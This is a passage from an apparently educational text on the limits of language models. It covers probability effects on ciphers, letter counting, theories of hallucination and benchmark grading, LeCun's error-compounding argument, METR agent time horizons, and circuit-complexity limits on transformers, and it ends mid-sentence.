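One test used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use it in online forums to hide spoilers, so it appears in training text. The team took ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They made a less probable set by swapping in unlikely words of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words of those sentences to make an even less probable set. Someone who decodes letter by letter follows the same procedure for all three sets. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences and 13 percent of the shuffled ones.

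The wrong answers also fit the prediction. When the team changed one word of an ordinary sentence to make it end in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 gave the expected word more often than the correct one. With a rarer cipher that shifts letters by 10 places, GPT-4 sometimes produced text unrelated to the input. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of "To be or not to be".

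McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones, and they tested both predictions on GPT-4.

| Task | Version expected to be easier | Accuracy | Version expected to be harder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled sentence | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Shuffled sentence | 53% |
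| Decode Pig Latin | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Shuffled sentence | 28% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31, which has no common use | 0% |

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82 percent accuracy in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, so sorting in reverse is not hard in itself. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in the peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, and found that probability affected them too.

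The 2023 analysis left out post-training. The team guessed that pre-training matters more because it lasts much longer, and a model with heavy reinforcement learning would test that guess. OpenAI released such a model, o1-preview, in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran part of their test set on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On shift ciphers, its accuracy was 92 percent for the most probable sentences and 47 percent for the least probable. It did nearly as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had done on the most probable, but its accuracy gap was no narrower, at 45 percentage points compared with GPT-4's 38.

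The effect of task rarity mostly disappeared in o1-preview, which scored about the same on common and rare versions until the team made the tasks harder, for example by having it sort lists in which every word began with "i". Even where the scores matched, the amount of reasoning could differ. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent, but it used far more tokens on the second letters.

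The newest model in these figures is several generations old. A current model might decode every sentence correctly, in which case the effect could show up only in the length of its reasoning. It might also run Python code, which McCoy and colleagues suggested as a possible fix because a program applies the cipher the same way however likely the answer is.

### Letters inside tokens

For a time, people liked to embarrass chatbots by asking how many r's there are in "strawberry". According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, models "until recently" got this wrong with full confidence. The usual explanation is that the model receives tokens, not letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) describes how an OpenAI tokenizer cuts the word into three pieces. It prints the middle piece as "raw", which would give the word one r too many, so the pieces must be these:

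| Token | r's |
|---|---|
| str | 1 |
| aw | 0 |
| berry | 2 |

The vector for "berry" doesn't contain its spelling, so the network has to learn it from training text, such as passages where people spell words aloud. It then has to add the letter counts for each token, 1, 0 and 2, while a person looking at the page only has to count. Anyone who knows how tokenizers work can therefore predict that models will make more mistakes with letters than with questions about meaning that look harder. Tokenizers differ, so one model may miscount the letters in a word that another handles easily.

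Models do learn a good deal of spelling, however. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words. GPT-3.5 got 99.8 percent right and GPT-4 got 99.9 percent. Models seem to have difficulty using the spelling without writing it out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply with only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word in its chain of thought, checked each letter and arrived at 1. (The quoted spelling omits an E, which doesn't affect the count.) Putting separators between letters helps because it changes the tokens. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) found that the tokenizer usually joins each separator to the letter next to it, so the letters are no longer merged into larger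 tokens.

Counting is itself difficult for language models. *CharBench* (2025), a test of character-level tasks, found an average accuracy of 50.3 percent across models. On its counting questions, accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had cut the word. If hidden letters were the whole problem, the way the word was cut should have mattered most. In a well-known error from August 2025, GPT-5 told users that "blueberry" has three b's and repeated the answer when they typed the word in other ways.

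In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights on a related task, counting the characters in a string. Without a chain of thought, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7 percent for words of one token to 46.2 percent for words of six or more. With a chain of thought, it fell from 100 to 75 percent. Words with more tokens are also longer, so tokenization may not be the only cause. To separate the effects of length and tokenization, Larni and colleagues made random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Tokenizers cut these into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for English. Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference between English and random strings, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier. Familiarity doesn't easily explain this result, since a model has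 seen "cat" far more often than "xqf". The result fits the idea that large tokens hide letters, though most comparisons showed no clear difference.

Small models still count poorly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on letter counts, and they scored close to the 33 percent expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to almost everything. Larger models do better, at least at counting the length of a string. When Larni and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models four worked examples first, those with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights got 70, 88 and 96 percent right.

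A chain of thought does not guarantee a correct answer either. Qwen3.6-27B scored 95 percent at recognising palindromes with its thinking mode off and 89 percent with it on. The best of the eight models scored only 6.75 percent at copying out the characters between two given positions in a text of a few hundred words. The tests did not include the strongest closed models of 2026, and a model that can run code does not need to count letters itself.

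### Why training on true statements still produces false ones

People who work on language models call a plausible falsehood a hallucination. Kalai and his co-authors, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They derive such errors from pre-training without relying on the transformer or on predicting one token at a time. They assume only that developers fit a model to the distribution of some body of text and that every statement in this text is true, since false ones would just add to the errors.

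The derivation compares generating statements with judging them. Take all plausible statements of some kind and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The model gives every statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. The same model can also serve as a judge. Suppose we show it a mixture in which half the statements are valid, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are random picks from E. We let the judge accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

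err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a fraction a of all errors, the model generates those errors with a probability of at least a. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up a share r of the training text. A well-fitted model should put about the same share of its own probability on statements below the threshold, and δ is the amount by which the two shares differ. Valid statements below the threshold hold at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each has 1/|E| or less, so errors below the threshold hold at least r − |V|/|E| − δ. The model's total error rate is therefore at least a + r − |V|/|E| − δ, and a + r is twice err_iiv because errors and valid statements each make up half the mixture.

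We can check the inequality using a person whose birthday does not appear in the training text. One date is valid and 364 are wrong, and the model can do no better than give each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It classifies all the wrong dates correctly and the true date incorrectly, so err_iiv is one half. No statement lies above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 percent.

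The argument needs δ to be small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ measures how much the pre-training loss would change if someone slightly rescaled all the probabilities above the threshold. If rescaling could lower the loss, training would normally have done it already, so δ should be small. OpenAI's published data on GPT-4 support this. Before reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. Reinforcement learning made it less well calibrated.

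### Facts that appear once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model can know it only if it appeared in training. For facts like this, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data by the number of examples. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should invent at least about 20 percent of the birthdays it states.

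The facts seen only once in training are used to estimate how many facts are missing. This does not mean that the model forgets whatever it saw only once. Alan Turing devised the method, which uses the share of a sample that occurs once to estimate the probability that the next observation will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in a large body of text, then many others are missing from it. Einstein's birthday appears often and models seldom get it wrong, while an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary.

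The full theorem subtracts small corrections from the 20 percent, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this correction is almost 12 percentage points, so the bound is weak. With 100 million, it is about 1.5 points, and the bound stays near 18 percent for a calibrated model. The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and independent, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Much of what people ask chatbots about is more regular than that, so a model can infer facts it has never seen.

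### Grading that rewards guessing

The inequality covers models after pre-training, and developers could in principle train the errors away by teaching models to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers strictly right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

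Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer 30. A second model gives the same answers to the 70 questions the first one answered, but guesses on the other 30 and gets 5 of them right. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks the second model higher, 65 to 60, even though it gives 35 wrong answers and the first model gives 10. Reinforcement learning with a simple checker has the same flaw if anything other than a correct answer scores zero.

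Kalai and colleagues propose changing the grading on the main benchmarks instead of adding new hallucination tests. Each question would come with a confidence level t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 90 percent, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it does better by abstaining and scoring zero. Some school exams already deduct points for wrong answers.

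The paper proves that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, and its survey shows that such grading is common. It doesn't report an experiment in which changing the grading reduced hallucinations, so it's unclear how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. Developers can reward abstaining without waiting for benchmarks to change, as the K2-Horizon team did.

### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

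Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, conclude more broadly that any model people use as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong, because no model can learn all computable functions. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a function that gives the true answer to every question, and they require both the model and the function to be computable. Such proofs use a diagonal argument. If all possible models are numbered, one can define a truth function whose answer to question 1 differs from the first model's, whose answer to question 2 differs from the second model's, and so on, so that every model is wrong about something. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this holds whatever the architecture, training data or prompt, and that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations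 by reasoning more.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a program that never hallucinates is easy to build. It would answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained further. The two papers count different things as errors, so they disagree less than their titles suggest.

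| | Kalai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | A plausible falsehood | Any departure from the true answer |
| "I don't know" | Valid | An error, unless it is the true answer |
| Models covered | Models fitted to a body of text, if they are calibrated | All computable models used as general problem solvers |
| Where errors should occur | Mainly on facts that are rare in training and follow no pattern | On some questions, which the proof constructs for each model |
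| Way to avoid them | Abstain, and give up calibration to the training text | None within the model |

Under Xu and colleagues' definition, the database program fails on every question it declines. Their theorem is therefore correct but of little use to a hospital or a law firm, because it doesn't measure how often people will ask the questions a model fails on. It establishes that errors exist, which is compatible with a model that is wrong once in a billion answers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the same distinction in its title.

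Whether a statement counts as a hallucination also depends on how truth is defined. *Innovation* (2026) examines the framework that Kalai and Vempala used in 2024, before they added prompts and abstention. That framework treats anything that belongs to the distribution the documents came from as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by assuming that statements are already divided into valid and false, which leaves open who would decide which are valid on contested questions.

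### What a hallucination rate measures

Neither theory gives an error rate for the chatbots people use. The 20 percent figure applies to a base model and one type of fact, while a chatbot has had post-training and may search the web. A measured rate depends on the questions, since the same model may be reliable on Einstein and very unreliable on minor academics. It also depends on how often the model declines to answer, since a model can have a low error rate either because it answers most questions correctly or because it declines most of them.

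In May 2025, besides the birthday question, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, and none gave the correct title or year. These spot checks show that models still invented facts after post-training in 2025, but a handful of questions about one person can't show how often. Hallucination benchmarks exist, but Kalai and colleagues quote the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index as finding that such benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". Search should help most with rare facts that are somewhere online. When it finds nothing, guessing still raises the score of a model graded only on correct answers.

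### Why these forecasts held up

McCoy and colleagues wrote that their predictions took the form "X is harder than Y", not "LLMs can't do X". They specified a task, a condition, and whether that condition would raise or lower accuracy. A single prompt that got a correct answer could not refute these predictions, because the researchers never claimed that a model would always fail. An experiment could have refuted them by showing that GPT-4 decoded shuffled sentences as well as ordinary ones.

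The popular claim that "language models can't count letters" leaves out the condition under which they tend to fail, and it became false once a reasoning model spelled the word out. The narrower claim that a model makes more mistakes when it has to answer without writing the letters down fits both DeepSeek models. The condition also suggests a remedy, which here is to have the model spell the word or run a program. For invented facts, it suggests checking a chatbot's claims about obscure people more carefully than its claims about famous ones.

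Only McCoy's team made its forecast before running the tests. People already knew that chatbots invent facts when Kalai and colleagues explained why, but the theory added an account of which facts are most at risk. McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected models to fail, since they could not see differences on tasks that a model always gets right. Few people ask a chatbot to decode a shuffled sentence, so a drop from 51 to 13 percent is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will meet such an error.

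## LeCun's argument that errors multiply with length

A model that rarely makes mistakes in short answers may still make one in a long answer. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, turned this into a general argument against autoregressive generation, in which a model adds one token at a time and never deletes any. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, he wrote that such models "are doomed" (LeCun, 2024).

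All the texts a model could write form a tree that branches at every token, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. LeCun calls e the probability that any one token leaves the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 1,000 tokens the probability is 0.004 percent. The probability falls to one half when (1 − e)ⁿ = ½, which gives n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e). For small e this length is close to 0.69/e, so halving the error rate only doubles it. The length is 69 tokens for an error rate of 1 percent and 693 tokens for 0.1 percent.

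LeCun's slide adds that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He described his redesign the same month in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A network would take a question and a candidate answer and output a single number, close to zero for a good answer and large for a bad one. The candidate would be a vector, not text, and the system would adjust it until the number was as low as possible. A simple autoregressive decoder would then put the answer into words. To give such a system knowledge of the physical world, LeCun proposes JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which learns from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel.

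The decoder in this plan still writes one token at a time, so LeCun must expect wording errors to do little harm once the content is settled. His formula, however, gives every token the same chance of making the answer wrong.

### What the formula assumes

An exact version of the formula needs no assumption about independence. Let e₁ be the probability that the first token leaves the tree of correct answers, e₂ the probability that the second one does if the first did not, and so on. Then

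P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

This holds for any way of producing a text, including a person writing an essay. LeCun's version replaces all these probabilities with one constant, and his prediction that long enough answers will almost certainly be wrong depends on that step. If the error rate were 1 percent for the first 100 tokens and zero afterwards, any longer answer would still have a 37 percent chance of being correct.

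In the interview, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reports that he showed the formula again at New York University in September 2025, this time with the words "assuming independence of errors" on the slide. The assumption greatly affects the result. If 1 percent of tokens are wrong on average but mistakes come in runs of ten, a run starts at only about one token in a thousand. About 90 percent of 100-token answers then contain no mistakes, compared with 37 percent if the same number of errors fell independently.

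The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an error. Suppose a model writes "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56" and carries on with 56. If the slip counts as an error, the assumption is false, because the model recovered. If it doesn't count because the final answer is right, the assumption is true by definition, but e is much smaller than the rate of visible slips. LeCun's slide gives no value for e under either definition.

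### Tokens that matter more than others

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens are easy. Once a model has written "the United States of", it is hardly likely to get the next word wrong. A few key tokens, such as a factual claim or a "therefore", depend on distant parts of the text or on knowledge of the world. With k key tokens among n, their model is

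P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest. They expect e_non to approach zero as the text gets longer, because more context makes routine tokens easier to predict. How quickly success declines then depends on how k grows. The table assumes an error rate of 1 percent on key tokens, none on the others, and 10 key tokens in the first 100.

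| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in a text of 10,000 | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1,000 | 90% | 0.004% |
| With the square root of length | 100 | 90% | 37% |
| With the logarithm of length | 20 | 90% | 82% |
| Stops at 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |

The first row still shows LeCun's exponential decay, only ten times slower. The objection therefore works only if key tokens become rarer as a text goes on, and Arbuzov and colleagues offer little evidence that they do. Their best measurement comes from a study of long texts, which found that about 9 percent of tokens depend on distant context. Elsewhere they describe the share of key tokens as small and stable, which would put real texts in the first row. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the decay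 curves rest on argument rather than on fits to data.

Arbuzov and colleagues also cite the success of majority voting, which they say would be impossible if errors were uniform across tokens. When researchers sampled several solutions to each school mathematics problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points. But voting can work even if every token is equally likely to be wrong. Solutions with errors in different places tend to end in different answers, so the right answer can win with well under half the votes. The gain counts against LeCun's conclusion because it shows that a system can make up for errors by running the model several times, but it is weak evidence about which tokens matter.

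### Recovering from mistakes

*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post, quotes a commenter called Razied who defends the argument on different grounds. A model is trained on text that people wrote, but when it generates text its own output becomes part of its input, and each token takes it a little further from what it trained on. In a chess commentary, it might state that a queen has been captured when it is still on the board. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the training text doesn't show how a sensible commentary would continue after one, and the model goes on as if the statement were true. Razied thought fixing this would require a collection of model mistakes with corrections, many times larger than the internet.

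This defence applies to models that only imitate, as Razied himself says. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer also rewards attempts in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, so nobody has to write the collection.

A blunter reply in the same discussion is that models that reason in writing sometimes reach a wrong interim answer and then correct it. When they do, the probability of a wrong final answer falls as the text gets longer, whereas under LeCun's formula it can only rise.

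In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a post on a Stanford website, Miranda (2026) replaces the formula with a process with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a system that is on track goes off track with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. After many steps, the probability of being on track settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, it is 91 percent after a thousand steps and after a million.

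Miranda is thinking of systems with a reliable checker, such as Lean, a program that accepts or rejects each step of a formal mathematical proof. If the checker rejects a step, the system backs up and tries again. He proposes testing the two models against data on how success changes with length, but he reports no results.

Checking doesn't remove the exponential altogether. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a task of N steps in which a system checks each step and makes up to R attempts at it. Let ρ be the highest probability that the check rejects an attempt, and α the highest share of accepted results that are wrong. The probability of completing every step correctly is at least

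[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

In their example, the check rejects half of all attempts, the task has 100 steps, and the system may try each step up to 12 times. If at most 0.02 percent of accepted results are wrong, the whole task succeeds more than 95 percent of the time, and the system needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. A system with no checker, one attempt per step and a 50 percent chance of getting each step right would essentially never finish.

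These probabilities are hypothetical, but the bound has the same form as LeCun's formula, with a different error rate. More attempts reduce the chance of getting stuck but leave α unchanged. To guarantee 90 percent success over 100 steps, the share of wrong results that pass the check must stay below about 0.1 percent, and over 1,000 steps below about 0.01 percent. Some tasks in mathematics and programming have checkers this strict. An agent that writes a market analysis has no comparable checker, although it could still do better than the bound if it repaired earlier errors.

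### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Some evidence suggests that a constant error rate is too optimistic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs before the fifteenth turn.

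Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. To find the cause, the team replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone accounts for part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suspect that the training objective causes it, because a model that has learned to continue a text in the way it began will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

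Larger models kept the total correct for more turns but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, and they could also take many more steps within a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while its reasoning version R1 managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

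LeCun's algebra also has an encouraging side, which gives the paper its title. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

To have a 50 percent chance of completing a 100-step task, a model needs to get each step right 99.31 percent of the time. For 200 steps it needs 99.65 percent, and for 400 steps 99.83 percent. These gains look tiny on a test of single steps, and they shrink each time the task length doubles.

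### A fault in training rather than generation

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) also criticises the method, but attributes the fault to how models are trained. Pre-training uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even where it would have got those wrong itself.

Their test is a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph. Several arms, each a chain of numbered points, lead out from a central point. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and gives the start, in the centre, and the goal, at the end of one arm. The model must write the path from start to goal. The only hard decision is which arm to enter, and a person could make it by tracing the connections back from the goal.

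Teacher forcing lets the model avoid learning this. During training the model is given the correct first point of the arm, and it can find every later point by looking up the one before it in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. Once the model has learned the cheat, it predicts all the later points well, so they no longer train it to look ahead. Only the first point could still do that, and the signal from one point is too weak.

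When the trained models had to generate the path themselves, they chose the correct arm no more often than chance. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and two versions of GPT-2 all failed even with two arms and paths of five points. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained models with the correct earlier tokens hidden, which made the cheat impossible. Some of these models learned the task, though not consistently.

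LeCun's formula fits these results badly. With two arms, the model is right half the time regardless of their length, because its only error is choosing the wrong arm, which it then follows correctly. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) points out that a model that has never learned the crucial early decision can go on to make a cascade of errors, so the two criticisms can overlap. But the remedies differ. A developer could address Bachmann and Nagarajan's problem by changing the training while keeping autoregressive generation. Reinforcement learning already departs from teacher forcing, since the model trains on its own outputs. The experiments used small models trained for this one puzzle, without a chain of thought that would let them trace the path back from the goal, so they show a weakness of a training method more than a limit on current chatbots.

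### How long a task models can complete

LeCun's forecast concerns long outputs, and the best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of agents' success against human time, and an agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for an hour.

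In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released August 2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least 270 times GPT-4's figure.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last number is a rough lower bound. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80 percent success was four to six times shorter than for 50 percent, and they had too few tasks to measure 95 percent. The agents they tested also struggled in messier settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to find the relevant information themselves.

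Even so, a 270-fold increase is hard to explain if only a major redesign could fix the problem. If an agent produces 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula implies that its chance of a fatal error is about 0.0007 percent per token. Either training has made fatal errors that rare, or the agents recover from most of their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues saw some recovery when they read through failed runs. GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had not worked, while later models were much better at trying something else.

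### A half-life for agents

The exponential form may still describe agents if it applies to stretches of work instead of tokens. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and METR's 50 percent horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25 percent chance of completing a two-hour task.

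The higher the success rate someone requires, the shorter the tasks they can give the agent, as these figures for a half-life of 16 hours show.

| Required success rate | Share of the half-life | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 5 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 14 minutes |

Ord's model keeps LeCun's curve but lets the failure rate fall from one AI system to the next. If that rate halves every seven months, every horizon in the table doubles every seven months, the trend METR had found by early 2025. GPT-4's half-life of 3.5 minutes means an 18 percent chance of failure per minute of human work, while a half-life of 16 hours means a 0.07 percent chance.

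Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant rate, they would have completed about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. He cautioned that this may come from combining people of different ability.

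In February 2026 Ord changed his mind, concluding that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Such a decline would also explain why METR's 80 percent horizons are less than a third of the 50 percent ones. Zhao replies that curves of success rate against task length can't establish it. Suppose half of all tasks are so easy that the agent never fails, and in the other half it has an even chance of failing every hour. It then completes 75 percent of one-hour tasks, 62.5 percent of two-hour tasks and 56 percent of three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 25 percent in the first hour to 17 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third, although it is constant within each task.

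Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. If both runs succeed more often than that, the second hour must be riskier than the first. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer data, this result disappeared when he used only tasks on which METR had timed people directly. The test relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and a task's difficulty might grow faster than the time people need to complete it. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works, so it is safer to treat the figures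 for long tasks in Ord's table as a rule of thumb than as a forecast.

### Errors that nobody corrects

LeCun's algebra holds for any series of steps that must all succeed and in which errors go uncorrected, whether a language model, a person or a machine carries them out. It gives a good reason not to treat a 50 percent horizon as a measure of what an agent can do unsupervised. But generating text token by token doesn't mean the error rate must stay high. In the interview, LeCun predicted that systems able to plan their answers would look "extremely different" from autoregressive models. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 both generate one token at a time, yet R1 completed more than 100 steps because it reasoned first, while V3 completed fewer than four.

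LeCun has other objections to language models that don't depend on the formula. In a later debate with Google researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he argued mainly that predicting tokens works for language because a vocabulary is finite, but fails for the physical world because the possible futures are endless. Longer time horizons on software tasks don't answer that objection.

The assumption that errors are final is most realistic for actions outside the text. An agent can correct a wrong sum in its next line, but it can't take back an email or restore a deleted file that has no backup. If each action has a constant 0.01 percent chance of such a mistake, the probability of at least one in 10,000 actions is 63 percent.

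## What one pass through a transformer can compute

Many problems seem to need more steps as they get longer. A transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a transformer should fail on these problems once the input is long enough. Theorists have made this idea precise by proving a limit on what a single pass can compute, whatever the weights. Unlike LeCun's formula, which depends on an error rate nobody has measured, the proof relies only on a few facts about the design. It is still hard to use a limit on one pass to forecast what a chatbot can do.

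### Circuits and depth

A circuit consists of gates, components that take in bits (zeros and ones) and put out a single bit. An AND gate puts out 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate puts out 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its only input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth is the time the circuit takes.

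A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families that contain one circuit for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve if the depth stays constant, the size grows no faster than some power of n (such as n² or n³), and the gates can count. These threshold gates each output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1, for some chosen k. One simple recipe must also generate every circuit in the family. Otherwise, a family could contain ready-made answers to problems that no computer can solve.

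These shallow circuits can add n numbers, multiply, divide and sort. They probably can't evaluate Boolean formulas of any length, an example given by Chiang (2024) in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*. A TC0 circuit can check that the brackets match in a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). But working out whether a formula is true seems to require more depth as the formula gets longer, because brackets can contain further brackets and the outer result depends on the inner ones. Evaluating such formulas belongs to NC1, a class of problems for circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of n. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0.

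### The theorem and its proof

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the number of layers, d, stays the same as the input gets longer, and that the network has c · log n bits for each token's vector, where c is a constant. They also assume that the operations inside a layer need only about that much working memory. A threshold circuit can then reproduce the whole pass with depth

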